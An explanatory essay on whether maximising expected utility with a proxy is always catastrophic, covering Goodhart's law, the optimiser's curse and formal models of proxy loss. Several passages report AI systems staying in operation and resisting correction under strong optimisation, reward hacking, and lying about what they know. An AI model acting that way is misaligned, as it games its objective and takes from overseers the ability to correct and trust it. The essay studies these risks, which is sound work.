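# Is maximising expected utility with a proxy always misaligned? Wrong utilities, wrong probabilities and Pascal's mugging

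## Expected utility, proxies and Goodhart's law

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics and philosophy of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent that follows it is called an expected utility maximiser. For each option, the agent assigns every possible outcome a utility (how good it is) and a probability (how likely it is), multiplies the two, and adds up the products. It then picks the option with the highest sum.

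Human and artificial agents seldom have the right utilities and probabilities, so they use proxies, such as a test score in place of an education or a quick forecast in place of what the evidence supports. Some writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want from them, hold that an agent that maximises a proxy will lead to catastrophe however good the proxy is. A separate worry is that maximising expected utility can lead an agent to give up something real for a minute chance of an enormous reward. Readers need to understand expected utility maximisation and how proxies go wrong to judge the first claim and to see whether the second worry is the same problem in another form.

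### A choice between two gambles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through a small case. Someone is going for a long walk and has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella to lug around has utility 5, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it at home gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The maximiser takes the umbrella. In general form:

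EU(A) = Σ P(o if A) × U(o)

where the sum runs over every possible outcome o of the act A.

The utilities 0, 5 and 10 are partly arbitrary. Multiplying each by 4 and adding 1 gives 1, 21 and 41. The expected utilities become 21 with the umbrella and 17 without it, so taking the umbrella is still the better choice. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number and adding the same constant never changes an agent's choices. An agent's preferences therefore determine its utility function only up to scale and zero point, just as the same temperature can be written as 20°C or 68°F. This means that a utility of zero does not mean "neutral", and an outcome with utility 10 is not twice as good as one with utility 5.

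The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful, and gambles are the usual way to measure them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff represent these preferences, and so do 1, 4 and 5.

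A proxy can rank every outcome correctly and still lead to the wrong decision, because it gets the distances between their utilities wrong. For example, a proxy might assign the walker utilities of 2 for wet, 4 for encumbered and 8 for free and dry. The ranking is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now has expected utility 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so the choice changes from taking it to leaving it.

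Why follow the rule at all? A familiar answer is that it pays off over many repetitions. Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, finds that answer too weak. Suppose an agent can save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000, and counts each life equally. The gamble saves ten lives in expectation, so the rule favours it, even if the agent will face the choice only once and will most likely save nobody. Carlsmith puts more weight on a family of theorems, of which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best known in 1944. It concerns an agent with preferences over lotteries that meet four conditions:

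- the agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness);
- its preferences do not run in circles (transitivity);
- some mixture of a better and a worse prize is always exactly as good as a prize in between (continuity);
- whatever two lotteries have in common makes no difference to the choice between them (independence).

Such an agent chooses as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function, and any agent that chooses this way meets the conditions. The theorem is about consistency, not about whether the agent wants the right things or believes what it should. An agent with a thoroughly wrong utility function can therefore satisfy all four conditions.

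### Two inputs, and two versions of each

Utility measures how good an outcome is and probability measures how likely it is, but the expected utility formula does not specify how to interpret either number. Some theorists read probabilities as a person's actual degrees of belief, others as objective chances or as the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. Utilities may express personal preference or, as the philosopher John Broome reads them, what is objectively better. If there is a standard independent of the agent's own beliefs and preferences, the agent's probabilities and utilities can both be wrong.

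Take a school whose head must choose a teaching programme for the year. The head wants to raise test scores and has a forecast of how the pupils will respond. Four functions are in play:

- True utility is the function that correctly ranks outcomes, gambles included, by the values of the people the head should serve, here the pupils and their families. It would take in what the children know, whether they still want to learn, and a good deal else.
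- Proxy utility is the function the head actually maximises in its place, the average test score.
- Evidential probability is the probability that the available evidence really supports, given past results and the experience of similar schools.
- Proxy probability is the probability the head actually uses, the figure in the spreadsheet.

There may be no single true utility function. The umbrella entry suggests that there may be no fact about whether the life of an ascetic monk contains more good than that of a happy libertine, yet a utility function has to give each life a number. Pupils and parents also disagree about schooling. The definition is still useful, because calling a proxy wrong assumes there is something for it to be wrong about.

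An invented example shows how the utilities and the probabilities can each be wrong separately. The head can drill pupils on test questions or teach broadly. Broad teaching is worth 5 in both true and proxy utility. Drilling is worth 8 in true utility and 12 in proxy utility if the pupils take to it, but 0 and 2 if it bores them. The evidence supports a probability of 0.5 that they will take to it, while the head's forecast is 0.9.

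| Utility used | Probability used | Broad teaching | Drilling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Evidential (0.5) | 5 | 4 | Broad teaching |
| Proxy | Evidential (0.5) | 5 | 7 | Drilling |
| True | Proxy (0.9) | 5 | 7.2 | Drilling |
| Proxy | Proxy (0.9) | 5 | 11 | Drilling |

Either error alone is enough to change the decision, but two errors can also cancel out. A head who cares only about scores but is too pessimistic about drilling, putting its chance of success at 0.2, calculates an expected utility of 4 for drilling and so teaches broadly.

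Something close to this has happened in real schools. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, studied Chicago's public schools after the city attached high stakes to a test. Scores on that test rose, but scores on a low-stakes state exam did not rise comparably, and Jacob traced the gains largely to test-specific skills and pupils' effort. Teachers also moved time away from science and social studies, placed more children in special education, and held some back a year pre-emptively. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* uses the term "test score inflation" for gains on a high-stakes exam that outpace gains on low-stakes ones, and documents a considerable amount of it in several US states. The Chicago pupils may still have learned something, but the score had become a poorer guide to what they had learned.

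### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the general pattern that a measure which tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimises the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975. As *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts, central banks in several countries had adopted monetary measures as targets, and in most cases the relationship between the measure and inflation then broke down. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his original wording, which is more general: a statistical pattern is likely to break down when somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper by Marilyn Strathern.

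Neither wording specifies how far the measure drifts from the goal, or how hard someone has to optimise the measure before it does. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) points out that the law is an adage and that attempts to state it formally are recent.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms that the adage combines. Garrabrant had first listed them in a post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, whose opening summary gives a basketball example of each. The examples here come from that summary, and in three of the four, height is the proxy and skill at basketball is the goal.

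- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Height helps, but a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably play worse than a star who stands 6′3″.
- Extremal: the proxy takes extreme values in situations unlike the ordinary ones in which it went along with the goal. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
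- Causal: intervening on the proxy does nothing for the goal if the connection between them does not run that way. A teacher who alters the grades has raised the grades and taught nobody anything.
- Adversarial: once a proxy matters, other agents have a reason to game it. Hopeful professional players may simply lie about their height.

The regressional kind is unavoidable, since any inexact measure produces it, but it is also the mildest. When no other kind is present, Garrabrant advises still choosing the option with the highest score, but expecting its true value to be lower than its score. This advice is sound when the errors are normally distributed. The other three kinds can be worse, because they can make the top-scoring option inferior to a middling one. Anyone who argues that Goodhart's law leads to disaster therefore has to show more than that the proxy is inexact.

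### Optimisation pressure

How much a proxy misleads depends on how much optimisation pressure the agent applies to it. This is an informal term for how far a choice procedure moves from ordinary options towards those with extreme proxy scores. For example, if an agent draws options at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, drawing more options applies more pressure.

Suppose the school draws teaching plans in this way. The plans' true values follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy score adds an independent error with the same distribution. The best-scoring of 10 plans will score about 2.2 on average, of which half, 1.1, is true value and half is error. The best-scoring of 10 million will score about 7.5, split equally in the same way. The overstatement caused by regressional Goodhart has more than tripled, from 1.1 to about 3.75, but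 the true value has risen by the same amount, so the school is much better off with the second plan.

But the calculation assumes that all ten million plans are of the same kind as the first ten. Ten plans from a staff meeting will all be things that schools normally do. Ten million may well include one that involves getting hold of the exam paper and another that finds reasons for the weakest pupils to stay at home on the day. High scores went with good teaching in schools that did neither, so the head has no grounds for expecting the same in a school that does either.

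Garrabrant's post has a geometric version of the same point. Suppose the proxy and the goal are correlated, each follows a bell curve around zero, and only combinations inside a large circle centred where both are zero are possible. With a modest number of draws, the option with the highest proxy value also tends to do well on the goal. As the number of draws grows without limit, the winning option approaches the point on the circle where the proxy is highest and the goal is zero, which is only average. The proxy and the goal are still correlated, but with so many draws the boundary of what is possible determines which option wins.

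An expected utility maximiser picks the best option it can consider, so it applies more optimisation pressure as its search widens. Manheim and Garrabrant say this is why Goodhart's law is especially critical for artificial intelligence.

Pascal's mugging is another well-known extreme case for maximisation. In this thought experiment, a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises a reward so large that, even with a tiny probability of payment, accepting has higher expected utility than refusing. An expected utility maximiser would therefore hand over the wallet.

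## The claim that every proxy maximiser is misaligned

The claim comes from an online discussion among people interested in AI alignment. One participant wrote that maximising expected utility with any proxy for human values is misaligned, even if the proxy is implausibly well chosen. The participant allowed that some goal might in principle be safe to maximise, but said that nobody could find it quickly, and perhaps nobody ever could. They concluded that "for practical purposes" any expected utility maximisation is "always catastrophically misaligned", and that there is no point in looking for correct goals to give a maximiser.

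The participant's claim is about one way of building an agent, not a prediction that advanced AI will fail in this way. The participant thought advanced systems would probably have values as opaque as people's, and would therefore be wary of pushing their own imperfect version of those values too far. The participant preferred an agent that is unsure what it wants and stays within the situations where its proxy can still be trusted. Someone else agreed about fixed utility functions but had more hope for an agent that looks for its goal in the world. A later reply suggested considering "proxy everything", including the algorithm an agent runs. An agent's probabilities would be an obvious further case, though the reply did not discuss them.

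### The argument and its two ambiguous words

The comment gives a conclusion and only a little of the reasoning. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. Any utility function that people can supply soon differs from true utility somewhere.
2. A strong maximiser's choice falls where the difference is large.
3. The loss there is catastrophic.
4. A better proxy only moves the place where this happens.

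"Always" can mean at least three things here. On a logical reading, no proxy with any error could be safe to maximise. On a practical reading, safe proxies may exist but nobody can build one. On a default reading, a proxy built in the ordinary way will fail unless somebody takes special precautions. The phrase "for practical purposes" suggests the practical reading, while the remark about implausibly well-chosen proxies sounds more like the logical one.

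Misalignment also comes in degrees. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), gives an example that distinguishes the two milder ones. Suppose only happiness, x, and beauty, y, matter, and true utility is x + y. Neither can be negative, and limited resources cap 2^x + 2^y at 20. The best attainable state has about 3.32 of each, for a true utility of 6.64. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends up with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty.

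This agent's ideal proxy loss, the best attainable true utility minus the true utility it reached, is about 2.39. Whether it has also made things worse depends on the starting state. If the world started with 2 of each, true utility has risen from 4 to 4.25. If it started with 3 of each, true utility has dropped from 6 to 4.25, which is an actual proxy loss of 1.75 relative to the status quo.

The claim is about the worst grade, catastrophe, in which true utility ends up far below the status quo. If "misaligned" meant only "short of the best", the claim would be close to trivial, since hardly any person or institution achieves the best outcome available.

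### Proxies that are close everywhere

On the logical reading the claim is false, and the proof is short. Let U be true utility and P the proxy, and suppose that they differ by at most e on every option the agent can choose. Call the truly best option b, and call the option with the highest proxy score c. The agent chooses c. Then:

U(c) ≥ P(c) − e ≥ P(b) − e ≥ U(b) − 2e

The first step holds because the proxy overrates c by at most e. The middle step holds because c has the highest proxy score, so P(c) is at least P(b). The last step holds because the proxy underrates b by at most e. The ideal proxy loss is therefore at most 2e.

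Suppose a school's head has three teaching programmes to choose from, and the proxy is never off by more than 5:

| Programme | True utility | Proxy utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 |
| B | 72 | 77 |
| C | 30 | 33 |

The head picks B and loses 8, which is within the limit of 10. No proxy this accurate could have led the head to pick programme C, because C's score could not exceed 35 and A's could not fall below 75.

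The bound also covers gambles, as long as the agent uses the right probabilities, because if no outcome's utility is off by more than e, no probability-weighted average of those utilities is either. The bound doesn't depend on how many options the agent searches. A maximiser that considers ten million programmes still loses at most 10 if the proxy is within 5 of the truth on all of them. If the best option beats the status quo by more than 2e, the maximiser is certain to improve on it. With the status quo at 60 and the best programme at 80, the head cannot end up below 70.

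Utility has no natural unit, so an error of 5 is small only relative to other gaps, such as the 50 points between A and C. We can rule out a catastrophe only if 2e is smaller than the gap between the best option and the catastrophic ones.

Some people who take the danger seriously accept all this. The LessWrong commenter quetzal_rainbow pointed out that the worry about maximising proxies is informal, not a theorem that any gap above zero leads to ruin. If someone found a utility function within 10⁻³² of humanity's own, they should use it immediately and accept the small loss. But quetzal_rainbow thinks people cannot specify such a function, or even one whose correlation with humanity's utility is above 0.5. The 0.5 figure is an opinion, not a measurement, but it shifts the dispute from whether every imperfect proxy must lead to ruin to whether people can specify a good enough one.

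### Proxies that are right where it counts

A proxy does not need to be accurate for every option. The proof requires only that it does not underrate the best option by much or overrate the chosen option by much. Absurdly low scores for bad options therefore do no harm, but a high score for a terrible option is dangerous.

Neth gives an example in which maximising a crude proxy loses no true utility. Resources now limit x + y to 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. With both quantities at least zero, the agent puts everything into y and reaches a true utility of 10, the highest attainable. Yet the proxy gets many comparisons wrong. It ranks a state with x = 0 and y = 1 above one with x = 5 and y = 0, although their true utilities are 2 and 5. These mistakes do not matter because both functions have their maximum at the same point. When all resources are used, the proxy is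 exactly 5 below true utility, and this constant difference does not change which of those options ranks highest.

Agents with few options are also fairly safe. In the teaching-plan example from the discussion of optimisation pressure, true values follow a bell curve and the proxy adds an independent error of the same size. If the head has just two plans to choose between, the one with the higher proxy score is the better plan three times in four. On average, the better plan is worth 0.56, the plan with the higher proxy score 0.40 and a plan drawn at random 0, so the head does much better by maximising this very noisy proxy than by ignoring it.

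### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

The obvious reply is that real proxies are close in the situations in which people built and checked them, but can be wildly wrong elsewhere. Suppose the head has a million plans, and the proxy is exactly right about all of them except one. That plan, which involves stealing the exam paper, has a true utility of −500, but the proxy gives it 100, more than any other plan. The average error over the million plans is only 0.0006, but the head still chooses the theft because it maximises the proxy.

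Average accuracy therefore gives very little protection. The proxy has to generalise, meaning it has to stay roughly right in situations unlike those in which people tested it. *Why Agent Foundations?* argues that training may produce an AI system whose strategies are labelled "good" in the training environment but stop being good in other environments. It compares this with human evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced people who use condoms. It also argues that such a system behaves approximately well in conditions not too different from training, and that the trouble becomes serious only under optimisation pressure.

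This makes the argument's starting point more exact. Leaving ties aside, a maximiser choosing among known outcomes picks a catastrophic one exactly when some available catastrophic option has a higher proxy score than every acceptable option. The proxy must overrate an available catastrophic option by enough to rank it first, so it is not enough that the proxy "differs somewhere" from true utility.

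The traditional reason to expect such errors is that human values are complicated. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* collects statements to this effect by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has worked on alignment since long before today's AI systems. They frequently said it would be hard, or at least not trivial, to get a usable specification of human values. They also worried about "edge instantiation", the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to lie at some extreme of what is possible. The essay also distinguishes an AI that understands human values from one that people can use to find out how good an outcome is, because an AI that merely understands them may lie about what it knows or stay silent.

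Complexity makes it very likely that any proxy contains mistakes, but it doesn't determine where they are. Neth's crude proxy left out half of what mattered, yet happened to have no mistakes at the top of its ranking. The argument therefore needs a reason to expect that the maximiser will choose an option the proxy misjudges.

### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky's reason is that maximising amounts to a search for upward errors. He called this Goodhart's curse. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of alignment ideas, explains it starting with an auction. Several people bid for an item worth $10 to all of them. Each bids $10 plus a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative. The winner has probably overbid, because the highest bid is usually one with a large upward error, an effect known as the winner's curse.

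The same thing happens to an agent that estimates the value of many actions and takes the one with the highest estimate, which decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. The curse is worst when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In an example from Arbital, five actions are worth 10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 2. Five others are worth −20 each, and the estimates of those have a standard deviation of 100. One of the bad actions will have the highest estimate about nine times in ten, and with fifty of each kind this is practically certain. The agent nearly always chooses badly even though its estimates are unbiased, because it favours the actions it knows least about.

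Yudkowsky applied this to the definition of the goal. Suppose people try to convey their true values V to an AI and it ends up with a utility function U. An agent that looks for very high values of U will tend to find places where U is higher than V, including places where V was conveyed wrongly. The agent does not need to be hostile or to know what V is. A wider search can also exploit smaller mistakes, so according to Arbital, the problem should grow with the agent's abilities.

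This argument is persuasive about a tendency, but it does not prove that the tendency always wins, and the article admits that nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions. It gives a counterexample from Garrabrant, in which two quantities jointly follow a bell curve and choosing the highest proxy score is still the best policy. The article also says that a wide search can be safe when estimates are very precise, when the options share most of their errors, or when the best option's lead is bigger than the uncertainty. The first and last conditions are closely related to the 2e bound, and shared errors saved the agent in Neth's second example.

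The article's other example suggests that a proxy is dangerous when a good world scores far below the maximum on it. An AI learns to maximise smiles as a stand-in for happiness. The number of smiles is highest in a universe full of microscopic smiley faces, which contains next to no happiness. If the AI had maximised real human happiness instead, there would have been more smiles than usual, but perhaps only 10⁻³⁰ of the number possible. In Garrabrant's case, there is no such gap between the good world's score and the highest possible score.

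One reader of the article proposed an explanation based on neural networks. If true utility depends on high-level features such as happiness, and a network estimates those features from a very detailed description of the world, then an agent that can alter many details can raise the estimate without producing the feature. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. An agent cannot do this in a case with only two quantities.

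There is also an argument that an agent should maximise its proxy even if the proxy is imperfect. *All I know is Goodhart* supposes that true utility equals the proxy plus an unknown error, and that every possible pattern of errors is as likely as the same pattern with all its signs reversed. When the agent averages over the possibilities, the errors cancel, so the policy with the highest proxy score also has the highest expected true utility. But this symmetry assumption is strong, because it makes the proxy right on average about every option, including one that scored highest out of millions. The optimiser's curse gives reason to doubt that the proxy is right on average about such an option.

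### From an error to a catastrophe

Even if a maximiser chooses an option because of a large error in its proxy, the result might be merely disappointing. Maximising one quantity has no general tendency to lower an unrelated one. If an agent turned everything it could into paperclips, an arbitrary ratio that nobody cares about would be as likely to go up as down. Human welfare is different because people have already arranged much of the world to support it, and a drastic rearrangement for some other purpose would probably undo that work.

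Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, turn this thought into a definition of catastrophe. They compare acting at random with pursuing a random goal with great skill. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network acts at random, so it falls over and is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises the output of an untrained network would do all it could to bring about states of the world that may look nothing like the present one. The first case gives what they call the contemporary value and the second, roughly, the primordial value, which they expect to be far lower. They define catastrophe as performance below a chosen threshold between the two.

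Their main theorem is about how much a designer has to tell the agent to keep it above that threshold. In their model an agent that knows its environment perfectly maximises a proxy for a true reward that lies between −1 and 1. If the agent's expected true reward is at least the threshold T, then:

bits of information about true reward in the proxy ≥ (1/a) × D(T, p)

Here p is the primordial value, computed with negative rewards counted as zero. D measures how far apart T and p are, and is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that does so with probability p. The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent trying to bring about that exact outcome would succeed, averaged over the environments it might be in, and a is the highest attainability of any outcome.

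If T is 0.5 and p is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With an attainability a of one half, the proxy would need at least 8 bits of information about true reward, which is very little. With an attainability of one in a million it would need at least 4 million bits, and with one in a trillion, 4 trillion bits, or about 500 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues explain the factor of 1/a as the information needed for a contingency plan. Any safe outcome the agent is pointed to may turn out to be impossible, so it needs a series of fallbacks.

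This is probably the most exact statement of the claim so far, and it is about practice, since the theorem allows for a safe proxy and gives a formula for what one requires. The size of the real requirement depends heavily on the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent. On that assumption, learning that people flourish in one outcome gives no information about another that differs from it by a single blade of grass. Human values are plainly not like that. A short description such as "everyone is alive and free" sorts an enormous number of outcomes at once, so the real requirement could be far smaller than the formula gives. More importantly, the two sides disagree about whether proxies generalise. Independence rules that out from the start, so the theorem shows how bad things get if proxies do not generalise at all.

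The result also covers only objectives that score outcomes, which the paper calls consequentialist. It excludes objectives that score an agent's actions directly, such as a reward for imitating what a person would do. An agent can maximise expected utility with either kind, so the result does not apply to all expected utility maximisation.

Catastrophe also requires that nobody steps in. People usually notice when a proxy has gone wrong and change it, as a school board can do with a testing policy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that this safeguard would fail for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation. Optimisation favours staying in operation and becoming more capable, because both help with almost any goal. It also favours resisting controls that limit the system, because those controls get in the way of high scores. The paper predicts a system that pursues the wrong goal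 and resists correction, sometimes before anyone has tried to correct it. If that is right, even a moderate error in the proxy could become permanent. The argument applies to agents with long-range plans and the means to carry them out, so it does not cover many maximisers, such as a route planner that minimises driving time.

### Whether a better proxy helps

The last step of the argument is that improving the proxy only moves the failure somewhere else. That depends on the kind of improvement. If designers halve e, the largest error over all the options, the 2e bound on the worst possible loss halves too.

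Designers more often work by patching: they find a bad option with a high score and correct that score. Suppose 1,000 terrible plans all outscore the best acceptable one. Once the designers have found and corrected 999 of them, the proxy is much more accurate, but the maximiser will still choose a terrible plan until they correct the last one. Patching works if there are few such plans, or if the designers can learn from each correction about plans they have not looked at. If the number of such plans grows as the agent's search widens, the designers may never correct them all.

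Marklund and colleagues observe that most known cases of reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its objective by doing something its designers did not want, have been harmless, and that designers can typically fix the objective. This does not reassure them, because in their model simple or random behaviour is safe and the danger comes only with great competence. We would therefore expect harmless failures among today's systems whether proxies can be repaired indefinitely or repair stops working above some level of capability. In their model, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount also both prevents catastrophe and gives valuable results, even with an imperfect proxy.

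## What happens to things the proxy leaves out

A maximiser does harm only if it picks an option that its proxy scores wrongly, and competition for resources is one reason to expect this. If a proxy leaves out something people value that takes money, time or materials to maintain, the agent can gain by spending those resources on whatever the proxy includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this process mathematically. Neth's paper, the source of the earlier example of happiness and beauty, is largely a critique of that model.

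### The model and its first theorem

The model describes the world as a list of features, each of them a number, such as how healthy people are or how much free time they have. It makes four main assumptions:

- Each feature has a lower bound, the lowest value it can take.
- Each state of the world has a cost, and the agent can bring about only states that fit a fixed budget. Raising one feature while the others stay the same always raises the cost.
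- True utility rises whenever any feature rises.
- The proxy depends on only some of the features, and rises whenever any of those rises.

Small changes in the features have only small effects on cost and on both utilities. The agent starts from the present state of the world and moves through states within the cost limit until proxy utility is as high as it can get. The model assumes nothing else about the agent's route.

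The first theorem is that if the agent settles in a single state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there. To prove it by contradiction, suppose proxy utility is as high as the budget allows but an omitted feature, beauty, is still above its minimum.

1. Lower beauty slightly. The proxy ignores beauty, so proxy utility stays the same.
2. The new state is cheaper than the old one, because less of any feature always costs less.
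3. Spend the saving on a feature the proxy counts, such as happiness. Since small changes have small costs, some rise in happiness will fit the budget.
4. Proxy utility is now higher than before, so it cannot have been at its maximum.

The same steps apply to any omitted feature that is above its minimum.

Neth's example of happiness (x) and beauty (y) shows how true utility changes as the agent optimises the proxy. The proxy is x alone, and the budget caps 2^x + 2^y at 20. Suppose the world starts with 3 of each, and the agent gives up beauty only when it has no other way to raise happiness.

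| Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | Budget used | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

At first the budget has room for happiness to rise without reducing beauty. After that, each further unit of beauty given up adds less happiness than the one before, and the last adds only 0.08. The first step brings true utility close to its attainable maximum of 6.64, so anyone who saw only that step would think the proxy was working well.

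Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a simulated system that recommends content to users. True utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. The designers put only the first two in the proxy, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimises the proxy, true utility rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly. Using any other pair of features as the proxy also ends in a net loss. If no feature can be negative, the designers' proxy leads to about 7.07 of revenue, 7.07 of engagement quality and none of the other two. True utility is then about 14.1, whereas 5 of each feature would give 20.

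### When the loss has no limit

The first theorem doesn't establish that the final state is bad, since the omitted features might matter little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem uses a further condition, which Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for every level of true utility u, the set of states that fit the budget and are worth at least u, ignoring the lower bounds on features, is closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must either break the budget or reduce true utility below u.

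The happiness and beauty example meets the condition. Happiness cannot exceed 4.32, because 2^4.32 is about 20, so a state with very negative beauty must have a low total.

Neth's other example, in which the budget caps x + y at 5 and true utility is x + 2y, does not meet this condition. Each extra unit of y requires giving up one unit of x but is worth twice as much, so the trade always increases true utility. An agent that maximises y reaches a true utility of 10 if x cannot go below 0, and 110 if x can go down to −100.

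The second theorem states that Compactness is equivalent to the following condition. For any proxy that omits something, any feature it omits, and any level of true utility u, however low, maximising the proxy eventually brings true utility to u or below if the omitted feature's lower bound is low enough.

Compactness gives this guarantee by ensuring that some state has the highest proxy score among the feasible states with utility at least u. From that state, the agent can again lower the omitted feature and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy counts, which raises the proxy score. Some feasible state therefore scores higher on the proxy than every feasible state with utility at least u, so the maximiser must choose a state with utility below u. This works only if the omitted feature can be lowered further, which is why its lower bound matters.

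The agent would end with a true utility of about −5.7 if beauty in the example could fall to −10, and about −95.7 if it could fall to −100.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell connect the condition with diminishing returns. They define a feature's sensitivity as the true utility gained per unit of extra cost when the feature rises slightly. In the fourth row of the table, the sensitivity of happiness is 0.08 and that of beauty is 0.72, so the agent is moving resources to where they do a ninth as much good. Compactness holds if three things are true:

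- no feature's sensitivity ever increases as the feature rises, and each tends to zero;
- utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each feature;
- the cost of raising a feature slightly never falls below some fixed positive rate.

### Balance in place of Compactness

One of Neth's two objections to this account is that the second theorem guarantees harm only if the lower bounds are low enough, and real ones may not be. For example, an agent that starts with 2 of each raises true utility only because beauty cannot fall below zero. With a lower bound of −1, true utility would drop from 4 to about 3.29.

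The other objection is that Compactness rules out bounded utility. Suppose no state can be worth less than some number m, and choose u below m. Every feasible state is then worth at least u. Without lower bounds on the features, feasible states can have features that fall without limit, so the condition fails. But a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth illustrates this by replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states in the same order, so the best state and the state the proxy leads to stay the same. He adds that unbounded utility functions cause problems in decisions under uncertainty, such as Pascal's mugging.

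He proposes two conditions to replace Compactness:

- Minimal Balance: in every affordable state with the highest attainable true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum in the status quo, and every affordable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the status quo.

By the first theorem, all the omitted features end up at their minimum. If Minimal Balance also holds, the agent misses the best attainable state, so ideal proxy loss is positive. If Actual Balance holds, the agent ends up below the status quo, so actual proxy loss is positive too. In the example, the best state without any beauty is worth 4.25, so Actual Balance holds if the world starts with 3 of each (worth 6) and fails if it starts with 2 of each (worth 4).

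Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing features to people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The proxy represents only some of the features, and a good settlement would not leave all the others with nothing. To defend Actual Balance, he imagines an academic department that maximises its number of publications. The department might gain by publishing more papers of slightly less significance, but no number of papers would make up for none of them having any significance.

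How plausible Actual Balance is depends on what a feature's minimum means in practice. A school that drops its choir to teach more mathematics may be better overall, but if its pupils are dangerously malnourished, no test score can make up for that. Only one omitted feature has to be like nutrition, so the condition is easy to meet when the agent controls a great deal and the proxy covers little of it. It is much harder to meet for something like a route planner, which can at worst pick an ugly road.

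### Broad and narrow utility functions

Neth also uses ideal proxy loss to work out when a better utility function is worth finding. If finding and maximising true utility uses up c units of utility, it is at least as good as maximising the proxy when c is no more than the ideal proxy loss, which is 2.39 in the example. But people can often do nothing instead. If the world starts with 3 of each and c is 1, maximising true utility gives 6.64 − 1 = 5.64, which is better than the proxy's 4.25 but worse than the 6 that people already have.

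Often nobody can obtain the true utility function, which Neth describes as a dilemma. A broad utility function is sensitive to many features, so it may capture what people value, but people typically cannot write it down and use it. A narrow one, such as money, is easy to write down but leaves things out, so maximising it eventually does harm. He concludes that decision procedures that maximise a function are often self-defeating in the long run, and applies this to cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism.

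One possible solution is to use several narrow proxies in turn, and theorems by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give this some support. If the agent must keep every omitted feature unchanged, and the proxy gives the correct value of the other features under that constraint, then any gain in proxy utility is also a gain in true utility.

Another proposal is for a person to regularly give the agent a new proxy made up of the features that are currently most sensitive. If the agent wastes no resources and moves slowly enough between updates, each step is an improvement. In a version that combines the two ideas, the proxy always contains the most and the least sensitive features, and the agent leaves everything else unchanged. This leads to the best attainable state, given some further assumptions about the shapes of the utility and cost functions.

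These remedies require a lot of knowledge. One referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), pointed out that you need the true utility function to work out sensitivities. Anyone who had that function could give it to the agent. The same referee noted that holding features constant can be harmful. If a tree is growing and its height is not in the proxy, the agent has to keep cutting it back. Neth makes a similar complaint about measurement, and prefers the rule of stopping when things start to get worse, which needs less information.

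### Proxies that leave nothing out

A proxy can also be wrong because it counts every feature but gives some the wrong weight, or because it tracks something merely correlated with what people value. The first theorem covers some proxies of the second kind, because its proof doesn't use the assumption that true utility rises with every feature. If people care only about x and the proxy is y, the agent still drives x to its minimum, as long as x uses some of the budget.

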